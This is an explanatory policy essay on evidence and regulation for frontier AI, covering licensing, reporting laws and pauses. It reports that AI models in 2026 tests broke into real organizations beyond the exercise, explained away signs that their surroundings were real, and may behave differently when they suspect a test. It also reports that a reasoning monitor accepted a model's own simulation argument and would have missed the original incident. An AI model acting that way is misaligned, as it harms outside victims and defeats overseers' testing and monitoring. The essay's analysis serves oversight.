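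The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

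These counts give very different rates, because each has a different denominator:

| Runs with intrusions or other unsanctioned actions | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6, disclosed by Anthropic in July | 141,006 test runs that could have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7, disclosed by Anthropic by September | About 481 million records of tests, training and other work | 1 in 69 million |
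| 9, in AISI's tests | 43 runs with internet access | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is more than 10 million times the lowest. Most of the 481 million records probably came from work in which an intrusion was unlikely. At least two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model had an open connection but could not reach its intended target. The most useful denominator would therefore be the number of runs that met both conditions, which may be small. AISI's 43 runs come closer to that denominator, but they cover a single model doing an unusual task.

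The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test runs that had internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. The first two organizations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If victims often fail to notice, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model has done no harm.

### Rerunning a near miss

After a near miss at a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to calculate the chance that it would have become an accident. AI developers can measure part of that chance directly by restarting the model many times from a chosen point in the record and counting how often it goes on to do harm. When Anthropic did this with the model that had stopped its attack, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

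The reruns also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything they found was part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly pursued the exercise. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behavior when the signs that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

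The two explanations call for different remedies. An operational failure requires better isolation of test networks, while a reckless model also needs different training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes including closer monitoring, stronger barriers around tests and new requirements for outside partners. The company also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. One monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the original incident because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation.

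It would have taken hardly any further steps for these incidents to become a serious accident at a single organization, since a model that breaks into a poorly protected company could as easily have found a poorly protected hospital. A catastrophe would have required much more. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or hid their actions. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses on its public models, and some of those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These are the company's own findings, and it has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to investigate independently. But there is no agreed fault tree for an AI catastrophe, so nobody can score these incidents the way the NRC scores a stuck valve.

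### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold subjects a model to a rule once its training has used a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate the total before training begins, using the approximation

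operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one.

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they are nearly as easy to check as the FAA's weight limit for drones, apply before anyone has tested the model, and exempt nearly all small developers.

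Computation is a weak measure of danger, though, and it gets weaker over time. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods had been halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, performance that once required 10²⁶ operations requires only 10²⁵ after 27 months. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, while growing budgets push more models above it.

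The thresholds also leave out computation that a model uses after training. AISI reports how far models get in its hacking tests with different token budgets, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A customer who pays for a longer attempt can get more out of the same model. Subject matter counts too, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in that field than a large general one. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he similarly warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

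The number of operations used to train a model also does not show how the model behaves. It would not have distinguished the reckless Mythos 5 from its better-behaved successor. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it does not replace examining them.

### A network with no planted weakness

Capability evaluations test for dangerous abilities directly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

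AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with a security company. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none, and it followed many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

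| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The sample is small, but it is enough to show a high success rate here. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would have had less than a 5 percent chance. However, the test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A company with alert security staff would be harder to attack.

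The result does support a decision that OpenAI had defined in advance. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

Evaluations are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a failure may only reflect poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers also need tasks that it fails. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish a limit. The Zero Energy test has now lost much of its value for the same reason. It can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra, except by how quickly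 and cheaply that model wins. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to remain useful for much longer.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A hacking test closely resembles real hacking because both take place on computers. Tests of biological knowledge resemble the danger they are meant to measure less closely. The best models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help an untrained person do dangerous work, but that person would still need to handle cells and equipment.

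*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that represented the main steps in making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual filters on dangerous biology. The others had only the internet.

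| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Participants could get step-by-step instructions from the models, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks.

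The trial was still too small to rule out a worrying effect. Because so few people finished, it had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that written tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice. It provides little evidence about experts, and it becomes less informative with each new generation of models. Developers already had newer models when the results came out, six months after the last session.

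### When a model suspects a test

Relying on any of these tests means assuming that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and they may behave better as a result. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. A model can learn what tests look like, so it could behave differently in them without anyone programming it to.

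The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a share *s* of runs. Only the other runs provide any information about its behavior elsewhere. After *n* runs without misbehavior, the rule of three becomes

upper bound = 3 / (*n* × (1 − *s*))

With 1,000 clean runs in which the model never suspects a test, the bound is 0.3 percent. If the model suspects a test in 90 percent of the runs, only 100 of them count as evidence, and the bound rises to 3 percent. Testers don't know *s*, the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, because models' written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects their behavior.

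Newer models appear to behave better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognized the test. Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back in a real network, but Mythos 5 had made the same statement while connected to the real internet.

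Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a fully realistic test needs real systems, which is how AISI's tests came to affect real people. Monitoring ordinary use avoids this problem, but it produces evidence only after the model is in use.

### What a new model resembles

Rocket companies estimate the reliability of a new rocket from earlier ones, and AI developers reason similarly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As part of that case, it claims the models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden tendency to act against their developer's intentions, partly because experience with earlier models had revealed none. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

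AISI's results show that an older model's performance can be a poor guide to a newer one's. Anyone who predicted GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol's would have expected no successes. The FAA gives a rocket's old flights less weight after a large gain in performance, and by that standard earlier models' results should get less weight in assessing almost every new frontier model.

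Trends across several generations of models are somewhat better evidence. METR judged from its tests and other evidence that Mythos 5's abilities were a roughly normal step up from those of earlier models. But behavior has not followed such a steady trend. Mythos 5 stood out as worse than Anthropic's other models on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, so a prediction based on its predecessors would have been too optimistic.

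Analog hazards are of mixed value here, as they were for drones. Human hackers are a useful guide to how an AI model might break into a network, and much of the same security advice applies to both. But they are less useful for estimating exposure, because skilled hackers are scarce, while $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. People often compare a model that acts against its developer to a disloyal employee. The comparison suggests sensible controls, such as limiting access and recording activity, but employers have never had to manage thousands of identical employees who might all make the same mistake at once.

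### Outside review

Companies hold most of the evidence, so an outside reviewer has to see what the public can't. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of the safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

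The Lewis panel had reached a similar verdict on the 1975 reactor study, finding the method useful but the confidence excessive. That panel had numbers to examine, whereas Anthropic rates its risk in words. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that the rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. Without a number, nobody can compare the risk with a limit like the FAA's 1 in 10,000 or check whether two people mean the same thing by "low".

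An argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited also gets weaker with every new model. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

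The terms of access limit how much such reviews can prove. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. METR saw much more data for the November work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check them. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

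METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four took part voluntarily, so a company with worse results to hide could have declined.

### Reporting deadlines

Laws that require companies to report incidents could turn scattered disclosures into an accident record. California, New York and the EU have each written one:

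| Law | What a company must report | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
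| EU's AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

Under the European code, a company has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

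Anthropic's intrusions would probably not have been reportable under California's law. Nobody died or was injured, and the company found no attempt to deceive it. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The European code comes closer to covering the intrusions because it includes cybersecurity breaches, but a company could argue that the harm was not serious enough. These rules mostly require reports of accidents and leave out most precursors.

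The deadlines also start only when a company learns of the incident. The earliest intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July had happened in April, and the January intrusion came to light in August, about seven months later. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought reports forward by 12 days, whereas a duty to search test records regularly could have brought them forward by months.

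None of the three laws requires companies to report exposure, such as the number of runs or hours of use, along with incidents. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether a rise in reports means that models are getting more dangerous, people are using them more, or companies are searching more carefully. The yearly incident summaries that California's emergency services office must publish from 2027 will have this problem.

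### Whether to wait for evidence

Most people in the debate over AI regulation agree that it should follow the evidence, but they disagree about what to do while there is so little of it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2025 that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because the companies that would have to produce it benefit from its absence. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research before any regulation. The first AI rules should therefore make companies produce evidence, for example by registering their models, documenting the risks, reporting incidents and giving outside researchers access.

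*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto, took a similar position. It argued that evidence includes models, simulations, hostile testing and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage. The report recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 adopted much of this a few months later.

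Opponents of early rules, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reply that a regulator who acts on speculation is likely to fix the wrong problem, as nuclear regulators did when they focused on large pipe breaks. There are examples in AI too. A rule written in early August 2026 from Anthropic's first account would have dealt with badly isolated test networks and missed the models' reckless behavior. A rule written from the 2025 written biology tests would have been based on more help to novices than Hong and colleagues could detect.

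The other common objection is that rules favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million. California and New York have largely met this objection by applying most of their duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, though this also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model from those duties.

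Both objections are strong against rules that prescribe how to build a model, because those rules require a regulator to know in advance what will go wrong. They are much weaker against a duty to search for incidents and report them, because a regulator can ask for a count without knowing which danger is real, and a mistaken reporting rule wastes some staff time. The summer's events are also a reason not to simply wait. Anthropic began its search because a competitor had disclosed an incident, and two of the organizations it had broken into learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.

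## Frontier AI: licenses, staged release and pauses

An AI company that must report incidents can still release whatever it likes, whereas drug makers and rocket companies need permission first. In 2026 the US government began to control the release of some AI models too, although Congress had passed no law requiring licenses for them.

### The June order and the Fable withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those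 partners together with the government. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of other countries. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to hold the models back. They were apparently worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could give anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1, after 19 days (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government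 standoff*).

Meanwhile, OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying this should not "become the long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

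The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

### Licensing in practice

In October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen the framework or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Conner had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. It argued that the government was setting the standard, choosing who got early access and deciding when to allow public release. None of these steps was a license by itself, but OpenAI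 had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree to a government request.

The center is left-leaning, but critics elsewhere agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, argued that the order had created an approval system that was voluntary in name only. On the other side, an analysis in Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the president can't lawfully require licenses without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department got around this problem by using export-control law, which Congress had written for another purpose.

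Conner is right about the effect, since a company that expects the government to pull its product will ask permission first. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes a license useful. The FAA publishes its casualty limit, so a rocket company can work out whether it will qualify, and outsiders can check whether the FAA followed its own rule. Nobody can do either with a secret framework. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, so the public could not tell a safety decision from a political one. Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review.

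The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, because any proper licensing system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. The order's test covers only hacking, however, so it would miss a model that was dangerous in biology or tended to act against its developer.

### Three bills and an audit law

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

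| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release | The government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
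| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, could begin issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately. This is the power that a regulator without an accident record to draw on is most likely to misuse or hesitate to use, because the standards and test results that should guide it would come later.

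Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold for blocking a model at $1 billion or more in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a secondhand account, adds that the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

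States have acted first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits usually check whether a company has kept its own promises, so a company that promised little could pass. Federal action may bring in outside auditors sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

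### The case for licensing

The standard argument for licensing frontier models is older than any of these measures. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, start from three problems:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
2. Once many people can use a model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse.
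3. Models spread quickly through copying, theft or publication, which lets people avoid the safeguards.

A company that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to deal with these problems on its own. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want government to oversee safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. Licensing is one way to enforce compliance, and they suggest licenses for releasing a model and possibly for developing one. Depending on the assessed risk, a developer could release a model freely, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. The developer would repeat the assessment when new information arrived.

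The events of 2026 support the first two points. OpenAI's models improved abruptly at hacking after GPT-5.6 Sol, and a jailbreak seems to have set off the Fable withdrawal. These events show that something should happen before release, but not that a license would work. A licensing agency must also be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, and that a badly designed system could stifle innovation.

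### Why drug approval is a poor model

People who want licenses for AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is distinctive because it combines two powers. It makes a company run experiments before selling a drug, and it can refuse the drug based on the results. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist, finds that this combination depends on conditions that AI meets poorly.

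Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so a statistician can combine their results. An AI model has many versions, and other people can adapt it cheaply by retraining a small part of it. If every version needs approval, inspectors will have too many to examine and will miss the dangerous one, but approving only the original lets a dangerous adaptation go unexamined. The problem would get worse if models began to design their own successors.

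Doctors also know what can go wrong with a drug. Liver damage, for example, has a definition and a blood test, and researchers have counted cases for decades. For AI, nobody has a complete list of possible harms, let alone probabilities for them. Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to develop this knowledge, and that regulators helped.

Finally, the FDA knows which companies are running trials and gets their results, but an AI laboratory might train a model without telling anyone, and other businesses may be the ones that deploy it. A country with looser rules could also attract developers whose models then affect people elsewhere.

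One reply is that AI testers don't need thousands of identical cases because they look for weaknesses by attacking a model, much as bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a crisis. Carpenter partly accepts this but knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a product is released. Someone would also still have to decide which test results should block a model's release.

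Carpenter also points out that drug companies often promise further studies in return for approval but are slow to complete them. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 such studies, or 31 percent. An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on the promise of later evidence could expect the same problem, unless permission lapsed when the developer failed to provide the evidence.

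Carpenter does not rule out approval. A government could begin with registration and incident reports, see how much it learns from them, and add requirements as it learns more. It could also pay people to describe disasters that have not happened, which Carpenter calls "speculative pathology". This resembles the pathways that biologists drew up for gene-drive mosquitoes. Carpenter warns that an imagined end of the world should not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

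Two of the incentives in drug approval may suit AI better than the statistical methods do. A company tests more when the regulator's standard is higher than its own, and it is more honest with the regulator when it will soon need approval for another product. AI companies release new models every few months, so they would need approval far more often than drug makers do.

### Regulating uses or companies

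Some critics would regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, made this case in 2024 against a California bill. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Under this approach, the medical regulator, which already has an accident record for misdiagnosis, would oversee AI systems that read X-rays. This works well for most ordinary uses. But it does little to stop a criminal from using a model to hack into a hospital, since the criminal won't seek approval, and it does nothing to prevent harm that occurs before a model has any customers.

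The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, whatever it builds. The regulator would not have to decide which version of a model counts as a new product, and could look at security, testing and internal use together. The FAA has proposed a similar approach for larger operators of long-distance drone flights.

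This avoids Carpenter's first objection and part of the third, since a company with billions of dollars' worth of computers is hard to hide. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. For AI, licensing the largest developers and requiring tests of particular models at set points seems better than drug-style approval of every model.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged licensing works if each step limits exposure and the regulator can reverse it. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is used over the internet, meets both conditions fairly well. The developer can admit a few customers, record what they do and shut them out. The Fable withdrawal showed that a company can end everyone's access to a widely used model at once, though this doesn't undo the work or hacking already done with it.

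Step size matters as much in a staged release as in a medical trial. Suppose trusted partners run 1 million tasks without a serious incident, and the public then runs 1 billion. As the section on gene drives showed, a step *k* times as large as all earlier use could bring up to 3*k* incidents. Here *k* is 1,000, so the public release could bring up to 3,000. Three smaller steps, each ten times as large as all earlier use, would reach a slightly larger total. Each could bring up to 30 incidents, but the developer could stop after the first incident.

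GPT-5.6 went from a small group of users to clearance for a broad launch in 12 days. Those early users were also poorly suited to reveal the danger that had worried officials about Fable, because a vetted company has no reason to look for a jailbreak. Trials with sterile mosquitoes have a similar limit, since they can't show how a gene drive spreads. The first stage would be more informative if it included people whom the developer pays to attack the model.

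Staged release does not work for downloadable models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's parameters). Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. As with a gene drive that can spread from a few mosquitoes, the main decision therefore has to come before the weights are first released. A regulator could ask the developer to host the model for some months before then and to test it with its safeguards removed.

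Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US framework leaves out open models and relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, which makes it a poor tool for models from Chinese laboratories. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little legal room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether courts would treat model weights as speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any license.

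Exposure to a model's risks also begins before release. Companies use new models in their own research, and the 30 days in the executive order count back from the first release to outside partners. A company could use a model internally for months before that. Anthropic's intrusions all happened in tests, so a license that covered only release would not have prevented them. For a model that might act against its developer, the first stage should be internal use, with limits on what the model can access. Of the three congressional proposals, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as testing models before internal use.

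### A risk limit without an estimate

In December 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked AI companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems was no more than one in 100 million. His statement appeared with the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The figure was meant to match the standard for nuclear reactors. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is this low from experience alone would take 300 million years without an accident. Reactor engineers have the same problem, but they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI systems have no equivalent set of parts with known failure rates.

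In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold defines what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to test, so they recommend using risk thresholds to choose the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

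Company safety frameworks mostly do only the second part. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking is a capability threshold, and the UK's AI Security Institute could test whether a model met it. Like the 250-gram limit for drones, such thresholds are fairly easy to check, but passing does not show how much risk remains. Two companies could give their models the same rating even if one had much better safeguards. Each company also decides for itself what is good enough.

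As reported, Anthropic's draft bill specifies the size of the harm in numbers but not its probability. The FAA's limit is 0.0001 expected casualties, so a rocket whose failure would hurt 50 people may have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of failing that way. The draft would let the government act only when harm on that scale was foreseeable and *imminent*, which suggests a far higher probability. Congress could reasonably choose a looser standard for AI than for rockets if the benefits were larger, but it should state the probability in the bill.

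### What an AI pause would have to specify

Public calls to slow down AI have been less exact than the biologists' letter of 1974 on recombinant DNA.

| Call | What it asks for | How anyone would check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | A halt to two kinds of experiment | A small field, largely dependent on public money | Better evidence or better containment |
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | "Public and verifiable", but no method given | At least six months, for writing shared safety protocols |
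| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | An international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | The tools would have to provide this | Not a halt |

The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 call to pause AI training and the 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The 2023 pause was meant to last at least six months and cover models more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can know how powerful a model is until someone has trained it. No leading company paused. Unlike the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, these companies were competing for a new market and did not depend on a public agency for money.

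The 2025 statement is even harder to apply. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and a company could claim until the last moment that its next model would not reach that level. Lifting the statement's prohibition also depends on consensus, so dissenters could block it, as in geoengineering.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the 2026 letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling *when* AI above a specified level of capability is developed. Anthropic's chief executive also takes up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The SAFE AI Act would turn pacing into law by letting the regulator limit the growth of a model's capabilities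 or of the resources used to develop it. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

Limits on resources are easier to check than limits on capability, because large training runs show up in spending, electricity use and the number of computers. But resource limits go out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency was doubling every eight months. At that pace, the same computers can do the equivalent of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, times as much training after a year, and a regulator would have to cut the limit by 65 percent every year to keep better methods from raising the capability it allows. Limits on capability avoid this problem but rely on tests, which newer models may be able to detect or may find too easy.

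Critics of an American slowdown usually object that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up. A longer slowdown would therefore need an agreement between the two countries and a way to verify it.

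During a pause, researchers would also have to gather the evidence for ending it. They can study today's AI models, and could improve monitoring and security a great deal. But if the worst tendencies appear only in more capable models, work on weaker ones can't fully settle whether it is safe to continue. A pause would be easier to end if its conditions were specific improvements in security, monitoring and testing, rather than proof that the next model is safe.

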